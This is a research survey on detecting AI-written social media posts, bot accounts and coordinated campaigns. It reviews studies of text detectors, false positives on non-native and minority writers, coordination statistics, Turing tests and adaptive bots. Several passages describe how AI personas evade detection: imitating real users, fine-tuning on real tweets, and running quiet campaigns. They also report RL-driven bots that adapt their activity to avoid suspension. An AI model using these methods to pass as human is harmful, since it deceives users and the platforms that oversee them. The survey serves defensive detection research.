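Yang and Menczer built the Fox8-23 dataset for their botnet paper by looking for ChatGPT refusals that bots had carelessly posted as tweets. In 2023, ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock sentence calling itself an AI language model. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76% were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites, so the researchers took all 1,140 accounts in the collection that linked to any of the three. They added 1,140 human accounts from older datasets, whose tweets predated ChatGPT by years.

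Most of the bot accounts were more than seven years old. A check for new accounts would have missed them, so creation dates are unlikely to be the main reason for *TRACE-Bot*'s near-perfect results on this dataset.

The text detectors of the time performed poorly. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's own detector did better when Yang and Menczer scored each tweet separately and averaged the scores for each account. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. With the best threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. But the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had only one or two very short tweets to score, and the detector gave both "thank you" and "amen"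 more than 60. OpenAI later withdrew the tool.

### Training on imitations of real users

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) attribute many detection failures to unrealistic training data. Machine-written examples are often made by having a model reword existing posts, whereas a bot with a persona has to join a conversation in a consistent voice. The team therefore collected discussions from 20 Reddit communities and 16 Telegram chats, and had language models imitate 6,326 real users in 17 languages. For each user, one model summarised the person's interests and opinions from past messages. Another then wrote a reply at a point in a discussion where the person had actually replied, at roughly the same length. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages. The team trained three detectors on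 these pairs, each starting from a different multilingual language model, and tested them on users who did not appear in the training data.

The detectors were also tested on Fox8-23, which was not in any of their training data. Each account's score was the average of its messages' scores. The table gives the AUC in each test.

| Detector | Messages, imitation data | Messages, Fox8-23 | Accounts, Fox8-23 |
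|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Trained on reworded social media posts | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| OSM-Det, trained on another dataset | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Trained on imitations, from XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Trained on imitations, from Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Trained on imitations, from mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The best detector's AUC on single messages fell from 0.969 on the imitation data to about 0.71 on the real botnet. A platform that removed individual posts based on such scores would make many mistakes. Accounts were much easier to classify, and the mBERT detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 with only 20 messages per account.

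Detection also varied with the length and language of the message and with how the imitation was made. The XLM-RoBERTa detector's AUC rose from 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters to 0.990 on those of more than 150. Its AUC was 0.978 on text from a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and 0.961 on text from one with 235 billion, while that of Binoculars fell much further, from 0.727 to 0.607. When the writing model had also seen the user's earlier conversations on similar subjects, XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.986 without them. It was at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it was 0.733.

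These effects are small for the trained detector, but they matter here because the agents of most concern run on larger models and remember their past conversations. Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that Fox8-23 is an easy test. Its bots used models from early 2023, and researchers found them because they had revealed themselves as bots. The bots also posted mostly about cryptocurrency, while the human accounts came from general collections, so subject matter may have contributed to the gap in scores.

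### What twenty messages add

Simple arithmetic shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose that the scores of human and bot messages follow two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same variance, and that each message's score is independent of the others. Averaging *n* messages leaves the distance between the two groups unchanged and divides the spread within each group by √*n*. If Φ is the normal distribution function and *A* is the AUC for one message, then

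AUC for *n* messages = Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(*A*))

For *A* = 0.72, Φ⁻¹(*A*) is 0.583. Twenty messages give Φ(√20 × 0.583) = Φ(2.61), or about 0.995.

The reported figure of 0.97 is lower, and correlation between messages is one explanation. A person who writes in stock phrases will do so in many posts, so twenty of their posts contain less independent evidence than posts from twenty different people. If *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two messages from the same account, the formula becomes

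AUC for *n* messages = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*) / √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*))

A correlation of just 0.05 between messages lowers the AUC for twenty messages to 0.97. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of messages would provide only as much information as twenty independent ones, so the AUC could never exceed 0.995.

The detectors' results fit this explanation. The Gemma and mBERT versions were almost equally good on single Fox8-23 messages, but their AUCs for accounts were 0.941 and 0.989. By the first formula, averaging helped the Gemma version as much as about seven independent messages would, and the mBERT version as much as about fifteen, although both scored the same accounts. The Gemma version's errors were probably more concentrated in particular accounts. Unequal variances or scores that do not follow a bell curve could also produce a gap. Yang and Menczer also could not guarantee that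 ChatGPT wrote every tweet from the botnet.

Averaging detector scores across an account's messages is more useful against long-lived personas than throwaway accounts. An agent that talks to people for a year leaves hundreds of messages to score, though that year also gives it the account history that other detectors treat as a sign of a real person. A newcomer who submits one pull request and answers two questions leaves too little text for averaging to help much.

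An AUC of 0.97 still isn't high enough to justify punishing accounts automatically. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people would catch about 63% of the bots. If 1% of accounts are bots, only about 39% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

Besides the mean of an account's message scores, *TRACE-Bot* records the highest and lowest scores, their spread and the share above a threshold. These measures could reveal an account whose owner writes some posts by hand and generates the rest with a model. But flagging an account because of a single high-scoring message would be unfair to people who post a lot. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human messages and its errors are independent, 63% of people with 100 messages would have at least one flagged.

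### Current commercial detectors

Commercial detectors have improved considerably since 2023. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages and machine-written counterparts from four models. On passages under 50 words, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human texts in any category, and GPTZero missed considerably more machine text than Pangram did. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 29% and 49% of the short human texts. The passages were reviews, blogs, news, fiction and résumés, so they only partly resemble social media posts.

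In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, 50 of them Reddit posts, or on 200 machine-written texts. With only 50 Reddit posts tested, the actual rate of false positives on such posts could still be nearly 6%. The journalist Tim Requarth had criticised such tools, but in April 2026 he added a correction to *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, accepting that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by major models, even when it is short.

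These results mostly concern text that a model wrote in its default style. An agent with a persona is instructed to sound like a particular person, which makes its text harder to detect. The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words from three recent models. When the models were given a plain request, each detector missed at most 1% of the passages. When the models imitated a specific author, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. For blogs, which are closer to what a persona posts, they missed 4%, 6% and 19%.

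Detectors can fail on social media posts when the model that wrote them was first trained on real posts. Dawkins and colleagues generated tweets on eleven disputed subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and tested detectors on equal numbers of human and machine tweets. When OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote tweets from a short description of a topic and opinion, GPTZero classified 94.5% and 97.1% of the tweets correctly. When the researchers first gave the models extra training on real tweets, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers also trained a detector on output from the same model it had to detect, which an investigator would rarely have. That detector did better, but its accuracy for GPT-4o still fell from 99.9% to 71.6%.

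Dawkins and colleagues scored single tweets. Pooling scores across an account's tweets might help a detector that retains a weak signal. But for the GPT-4o version with the most extra training, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.495, which is no better than chance, so averaging twenty of its scores would not help.

FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026), from the University of Florida, similarly found that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors unable to distinguish its writing from a person's. The favourable and unfavourable studies are compatible because current tools are good at catching operators who accept a model's ordinary prose, but much less reliable against those who don't. None of these commercial tests combined scores across an account's messages.

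Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles and found that they disagreed on 118. Pangram labelled 108 of those articles as AI-written, while GPTZero labelled them as human-written.

### People whom detectors wrongly flag

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from a 2023 test described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The essays that all seven mislabelled had unusually low perplexity. People with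 a smaller vocabulary in a language tend to use common words, and a detector that measures predictability can mislabel their writing as machine-written.

The two groups of essays also differed in subject and setting. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) kept the author and content constant by using 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The study ran 13 freely available detectors at their standard settings. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the share wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability measure, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25%. Some of the highest rates probably reflect badly chosen thresholds.

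Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained detector, from 17% to 8%. Detectors therefore do not consistently penalise awkward English, since some react more strongly to polished English. Park and colleagues did not test the commercial tools, or manuscripts that native speakers had written from the start.

In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran research detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019. Hardly anyone could have used a language model to write a comment then, so nearly every flag was an error. They excluded comments of 50 tokens or fewer because early tests on shorter comments gave worse results. The table compares their Reddit results with those of Park and colleagues for the two detectors that both teams tested.

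| Detector | Academic manuscripts | Republican subreddit | Democratic subreddit | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 14.6% | 15.2% | 21.4% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| RAIDAR | not tested | 11.2% | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| Ghostbuster | not tested | 18.1% | 13.3% | 12.5% |

Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts but about one in five comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter. A false positive rate measured on one kind of writing can therefore be badly wrong for another. Dutta and colleagues warn that detectors may silence Black users, and the first two rows support this, but the other two detectors flagged comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter least often. The bias therefore depends on the tool.

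*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that posts in autism communities on Reddit were more likely than other posts to be flagged as AI-generated. It used OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which wrongly flagged 93% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' test. The finding is a reason to test newer tools, but it doesn't show much about how they perform.

The best commercial tools mistake human writing for machine text far less often. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It caught 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English, against 36% for an open detector. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. But those passages came from well-known writers, whose prose is unlikely to resemble that of a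 newcomer posting in a second language.

A detector's false positive rate also depends heavily on how its user treats partial results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a detection. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when both "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts counted.

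Pooling scores across messages can make false positives worse for people whose natural style resembles a model's. It removes errors that vary at random from one message to the next, but these people will consistently receive high scores. After a hundred messages, the detector will wrongly classify such a person's writing as machine-written with high confidence. Testers should therefore count false positives by person as well as by message.

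### A machine-written message does not prove an autonomous account

Even a perfect text detector could not tell a disguised agent from a person who translates their own posts with AI. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the tool's intended scope.

The Reddit study shows how hard it is to infer more from text alone. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments often came from a small share of users, who could be bots or enthusiastic ChatGPT users. One of the highest rates was in a forum for teenagers, where the share of comments flagged as machine-written peaked at 8.5% in February 2023. La Cava and colleagues suggest that teenagers adopted the tools early. But the forum's rate was high throughout the study period, which began in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Some of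 the flags may therefore reflect how teenagers write.

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and a person should review any case that could lead to punishment. Dawkins and colleagues likewise treat a text score as one piece of evidence to combine with information about the account and its connections to others.

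## Finding hidden links between accounts from their behaviour and timing

Coordination detection compares accounts to find groups that behave more alike than unconnected people would, whereas text and account classifiers assess each account separately. Coordination detection doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote the posts, so it can also link accounts that people run by hand.

### From a shared trace to a cluster

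*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method that much later work follows. The investigator first guesses what one operator's accounts would have in common and chooses a trace to match, such as links, images, hashtags, reposts, posting times or usernames. The investigator then records which accounts left which traces, calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, keeps only the most similar pairs and looks for groups of accounts that these pairs connect. The method needs no labelled examples, but a person should inspect the resulting groups.

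Pacheco and colleagues looked for hidden links between accounts in five collections of Twitter data. In one collection, they found 7,879 accounts that had used the same usernames as other accounts at different times. One group of six accounts switched between pro-Trump and anti-Trump names and appeared to be raising money from both sides. In another collection, they reasoned that an operator who used a language model to reword posts might still keep the same hashtags in the same order. They found 1,809 accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags as another account on the same day.

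Botometer gave human-like scores to most of the coordinated accounts in two of the three collections where a check was possible, so looking for bots would have missed much of the coordination.

In three of the five cases, Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5% or 1% of pairs of accounts. This kind of cutoff always keeps some pairs, even if nobody is coordinating. They suggested testing whether each link could have arisen by chance, but left that to later work.

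### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 accounts are active in a week. Accounts A and B each post ten links, six of which they share, and so do accounts C and D. Cosine similarity, a common measure, divides the number of shared links by the square root of the product of the two accounts' totals. Both pairs score 6/√(10 × 10) = 0.6.

C and D posted front-page stories, each of which half of all accounts also posted. A and B posted obscure pages, each of which only ten accounts posted. If *q* is the chance that an unconnected account would post any one of the ten links, the chance of at least six matches is

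P(six or more) = Σ C(10, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 6 to 10

where C(10, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* links out of ten.

| Pair and comparison group | *q* | Expected matches | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D, among all 1,000 accounts | 50% | 5 | 38% |
| A and B, among all 1,000 accounts | 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 5 billion |
| A and B, among 50 beekeepers | 20% | 2 | 0.6% |

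Among 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 pairs, and a 1% cutoff would flag about 5,000 of them by chance alone. The overlap between accounts A and B therefore doesn't prove that they are connected, even though it is more striking than the overlap between C and D.

The last row shows how a shared interest changes the result. Suppose A and B belong to a group of 50 beekeepers, and all ten accounts that posted each obscure page are members, so each member had a 20% chance of posting a given page. The 50 members form 1,225 pairs, and about eight of those would have six or more links in common without any coordination. In this case A and B are only two hobbyists who read the same websites, but an investigator who didn't know about the group would have accused them.

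### Error rates on known operations

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) developed the test against chance that Pacheco and colleagues had proposed. For each pair of accounts, they used 100,000 random draws to estimate how similar the two would be if each kept its level of activity but picked items in proportion to their popularity. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs had almost the same similarity, about 0.74, but chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

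They calculated these probabilities for reposts, hashtags and links, and multiplied them to rank accounts by suspicion. Across nine operations that platforms had identified, the best version had a mean AUC of about 0.75. It separated the accounts in a Venezuelan operation almost perfectly and reached 0.97 on the Cuban one, but scored 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. These figures cover only accounts active enough to score. About half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts had too little qualifying activity, so the method would miss a larger share of them than the AUC suggests.

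Some apparent false positives may be correct detections. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) warns that the ordinary accounts in such data can include unlabelled coordinated spammers. According to *Setting the clock* (2026), longer time windows may find more of an operation's accounts but also connect them to other people who repost the same content.

Some groups are too small or too loosely coordinated for any method to find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out where that limit lies. They convert each pair's probability *p* into a score, −ln *p*, which averages 1 for unconnected pairs. The signal strength *μ* is how far the average for coordinated pairs exceeds 1. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if *μ* is below about

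√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

The table applies this formula to 10,000 accounts. The last column converts *μ* back into a typical *p* for a coordinated pair. The typical *p* for an unconnected pair is 0.37.

| Accounts in the group | Minimum *μ* | Typical *p* at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Investigators can therefore detect a group of a hundred accounts from very slight similarities, but they can link just two accounts only if the pair behave strikingly alike. The formula is an approximation for large populations, so the value for two accounts is rough. Combining several independent kinds of behaviour lowers the minimum *μ*, and four equally informative kinds halve it.

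Iannucci and colleagues also analysed 26 known operations. Their methods almost always found unusually dense clusters, even when those clusters did not match the operation, so a dense cluster is poor evidence by itself. The results also depended on how they defined chance, for example whether the definition allowed for people's daily routines or for many people reacting to the same viral post.

### When every account writes its own text

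In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much detection weakens when a language model rewords a campaign's messages. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts. They then added made-up campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. For each campaign channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus posts promoting a fictional claim.

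The older detectors worked only when the campaign left the exact trace they were looking for.

| Trace | AUC when present | AUC when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Near-simultaneous posts | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | no better than guessing |

A fourth detector compared the meaning of posts, so it could link accounts that pushed the same message without sharing any wording. It used a model that places English and Russian sentences with similar meanings close together. The detector had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign whose channels promoted the claim four times a day, including campaigns that mixed the two languages.

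The detector did much worse on quiet campaigns, which promoted a vague claim once a day. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the harder of these campaigns, it had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels among about 195 ordinary ones, it would raise about 32 false alarms for eight correct flags, a precision of 20%. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, and their operator never reacted to detection, so a real operation could be harder to find.

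Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where language models also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The meaning detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61. One reason was that the campaign channels posted more ordinary material than before, which diluted the signal. The larger reason was that the simulated channels were already about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. If people start writing more of their posts with the same few models, detectors may face the same problem on real platforms.

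Agents can also coordinate without instructions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 50 agents, ten of which were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the ten knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they regularly voted on strategy.

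| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Voting on strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts that went to the group's own posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |

Even the campaign agents that did not know their teammates were far more alike than the ordinary agents. An operator who keeps agents from communicating may still leave a pattern. But the ordinary agents came equally from both political sides, while the campaign agents all supported one candidate. Real supporters of a candidate would also resemble each other, so a fairer test would compare the campaign agents with ordinary agents on the same side.

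On Moltbook, timing revealed a link between four accounts that the text of their comments did not. Li found that the four had written about 32% of the comments collected in the early weeks, almost all of them on a single day. Their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, and no more similar between accounts than within each one. But on the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The comments typically appeared about 12 minutes after the post. If the accounts had commented independently, after random waits averaging 12 minutes, the median gap would have been around eight minutes. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, most likely with a script that worked through posts in order. The timing strongly supports a common script, although several people could have shared it.

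Shared targets and shared equipment can also link accounts after their wording changes. The four accounts nearly always chose new posts with few votes. Technical records, such as the browser updates that revealed a fleet of agents on a telecom carrier's site, don't depend on text, but usually only the platform can see them.

### The debate over AI swarms

The best-known warning about coordinated agents is a 2026 paper in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

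They propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of the detectors. The argument for focusing on coordination is that nobody has to rule on which opinions are true. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts with a high swarm score. Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms, and an international network of universities, charities and public bodies would pool evidence. Platforms would also deny advertising revenue to swarm content.

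Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will adapt, that real grassroots campaigns can also come in sudden bursts, that governments could use detection rules against platforms they dislike, and that false reports could turn a shield against legitimate speakers. They also cite a study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which AI could overcome. The result also fits the view that changing minds this way is hard, whether people or AI write the posts.

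Later detection results raise problems for two of the proposals. Iannucci and colleagues found dense clusters almost everywhere they looked, so continuous scanning will keep finding them, and a shield that labels posts on that basis would mislabel many people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, but in the Telegram study the simulated public was so uniform that detectors failed for reasons that did not apply to real data. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, including Schroeder, have since run simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents in *IO Factory* (2026). Their system measures how far a campaign shifts the opinions of a simulated public. It would be worth checking how similar that public's posts are before using the system to evaluate detectors.

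### What posting rhythm can and cannot show

Timing can also help classify a single account. Li did this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. But an agent can post irregularly without any human prompting.

Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours but posts only when it finds something worth answering, which happens at random on a share *s* of wakings. The ratio is then √(1 − *s*). An agent that posts on half its wakings scores 0.71, which puts it in Li's mixed group although no person has intervened. It must post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to count as autonomous. A long interruption can raise the ratio even further. An agent with nineteen gaps of four hours and one of 68 hours has a ratio of 1.9, well above the level that Li treats as a sign of human influence.

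Li describes such an interruption on Moltbook, a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The shutdown is Li's main evidence that the measure works, yet the paper contradicts itself about what happened afterwards. In one passage, irregular accounts returned first because their owners were paying attention. In another, regular agents resumed before human operators, and the share of accounts classed as autonomous rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Since every agent needed a person to reconnect it, a quick return mainly shows that the owner noticed the outage. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or prompted, and could not classify the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts.

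Other work on Moltbook gives more reason for caution:

- *Form Without Function* (2026) looked at 100 of the most active agents and classed 99 as irregular. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts were plainly automated. The analysis counted comments as well as posts, so its ratios are not directly comparable with Li's.
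- The researchers behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) woke their own agents every 20 minutes and restarted some sessions by hand after technical faults. A person therefore changed the agents' rhythm without telling them what to write.
- According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent can keep perfect time and still express only what its owner specified.

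Very fast or very regular activity is good evidence of automation. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, used such machine signatures to choose three Moltbook agents for close study and rule out human puppeteers. Irregular activity is weak evidence of whether a person is involved, so treating it as a sign of a human user on an ordinary social network would be a mistake.

### Lone agents and real movements

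One agent with one account leaves no link to find. The formula from Iannucci and colleagues divides by zero for a group of one, because there are no pairs to compare. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes a person running a single fake account as inauthentic but not coordinated. Many of the cases that worry open-source maintainers involve changes from one unfamiliar contributor. If the same operator runs another agent on a different project, a link may exist, but finding it would require comparing the two projects.

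Groups of real people can also look like hidden networks. Fans who agree to post a song's hashtag the moment it comes out leave the same trace as scheduled bots. The largest one-day cluster in the hashtag study by Pacheco and colleagues had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The app wrote and sent the messages, but on behalf of users who wanted stricter gun laws.

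In the Telegram study, the mistakes also fell unevenly across political groups. For the quiet campaign that required flagging 16.6% of ordinary channels, the detector flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The detector mostly flagged channels that repeat the same sources as one another, which is common and not deceptive.

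*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reports that researchers have been much less successful at telling authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination than at detecting coordination. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) tried to tell them apart by also measuring propaganda in the posts. One coordinated community consisted of protesting activists. Another was the second least coordinated in the study and would have seemed harmless, but its more coordinated members used more propaganda, which was treated as a sign of malicious intent. This approach again requires judging content, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues hoped to avoid, and heavy use of propaganda still doesn't show that one operator controls the accounts. Better evidence of who controls them comes from the platform's log-in and device records, and from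 asking the members of a suspected group who they are and how they organise.

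## Experiments on whether people can tell

Asking suspected accounts who they are helps only if people can judge the answers, and an early test suggested that they judge badly. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) set up a private server running the social network software Mastodon, where students discussed world politics with 30 bots, one for each combination of ten personas and three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2). The experiment ran for three rounds of four days. The students knew that bots were present, but not how many. In 36 surveys, 26 students ticked the accounts they believed were bots, and they classified 42% of accounts correctly.

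This result is less damning than it sounds. Each round had 30 bots and an average of 12 students, so a student who marked every account as a bot would have been right about 71% of the time. Most students marked only a few accounts, and the students found 21% to 25% of each model's bots. The researchers also gave each student a persona to act out, with the same instructions as the bots, which must have made the humans harder to recognise.

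How well students spotted bots depended more on the persona than on the model. Their F1 score ranged from 31% to 36% across the three models, but from 13% to 59% across the ten personas. They most easily spotted a humorous, optimistic account aimed at young voters, and were worst at spotting a joking freelance journalist and a young woman who wrote about environmental politics. Radivojevic and colleagues had modelled both of these on real influence accounts, and suggest that personas that are good at spreading misinformation may also be hard to identify as bots, although they had modelled most of the other personas on such accounts too.

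### Choosing between a person and a machine

In a three-party Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gave 126 students and 158 paid online participants five minutes for each pair of chats. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. Both included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human.

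| System | 5 minutes, students | 5 minutes, online participants | 15 minutes, online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
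| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would correctly identify the machine half the time. The interrogators' accuracy is 100% minus the figure in the table and can be read like an AUC. It was 0.83 against ELIZA in the longer test and, across both groups, 0.27 against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

The interrogators' accuracy of 0.27 is well below the roughly 0.5 expected if the two witnesses had seemed the same. They were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than an actual person does.

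A score close to chance is harder to interpret, because a small study can produce one even if people have some skill. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether Finnish language and culture would give a model away. In its 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Leaving out the undecided games, that result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 67%.

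GPT-5, the newest model that Jones and Bergen tested, came out in 2025 and is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. But newer models may not automatically be better at passing as human. GPT-5 fooled fewer people than GPT-4.5, although its test was longer and had different participants. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised the overall rate at which it passed as human from 36% to 73%, a bigger change than the gap between any two models with personas.

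Machines are much worse at passing as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges accepted real speakers as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, while no artificial voice exceeded 38% in either language. An AI agent may therefore be easier to identify on a call than in a text chat, but the test used models from 2025 and earlier.

### From five minutes to months of shared work

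Tripling the length of the chats did not make Jones and Bergen's interrogators reliable. The median conversation had 22 messages in the longer test and eight in the shorter one, and the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people shown a real group discussion and a generated one picked the real one 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to tell apart. As with text detectors, more messages of the same kind may add little new evidence.

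Over months of shared work, a colleague learns whether a contributor writes reliable code, keeps promises and remembers why the group rejected an earlier idea. An agent with incomplete notes could pass a short chat but fail here. But the agent also has advantages that a live test removes. It can look up the project's history before replying, and its colleagues have no reason to suspect it and no known human to compare it with. None of these experiments followed disguised agents through months of joint work, so they can't show which effect is stronger. Jones and Bergen think tests lasting several hours might be harder for models.

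Knowing someone personally might help to expose an agent that takes over their account. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one member of their team from ten years of private messages. Friends and colleagues who chatted with the real person and the system together picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a friend imitating that person, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also discouraged personal questions unrelated to the set topic, which a suspicious friend would ask first. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate test in which imitations fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances.

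### People and detectors against adaptive bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and software detected bots among the same accounts. The data came from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a research platform that imitates a social network. Eighty bots promoted views on four American policy questions, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) decided when each bot would post, like, follow or stay quiet. Its reward rose when the bots gained influence and fell when an automatic detector suspended one. The bots therefore adapted their activity, but the program controlling them was not a language model that could hold a conversation.

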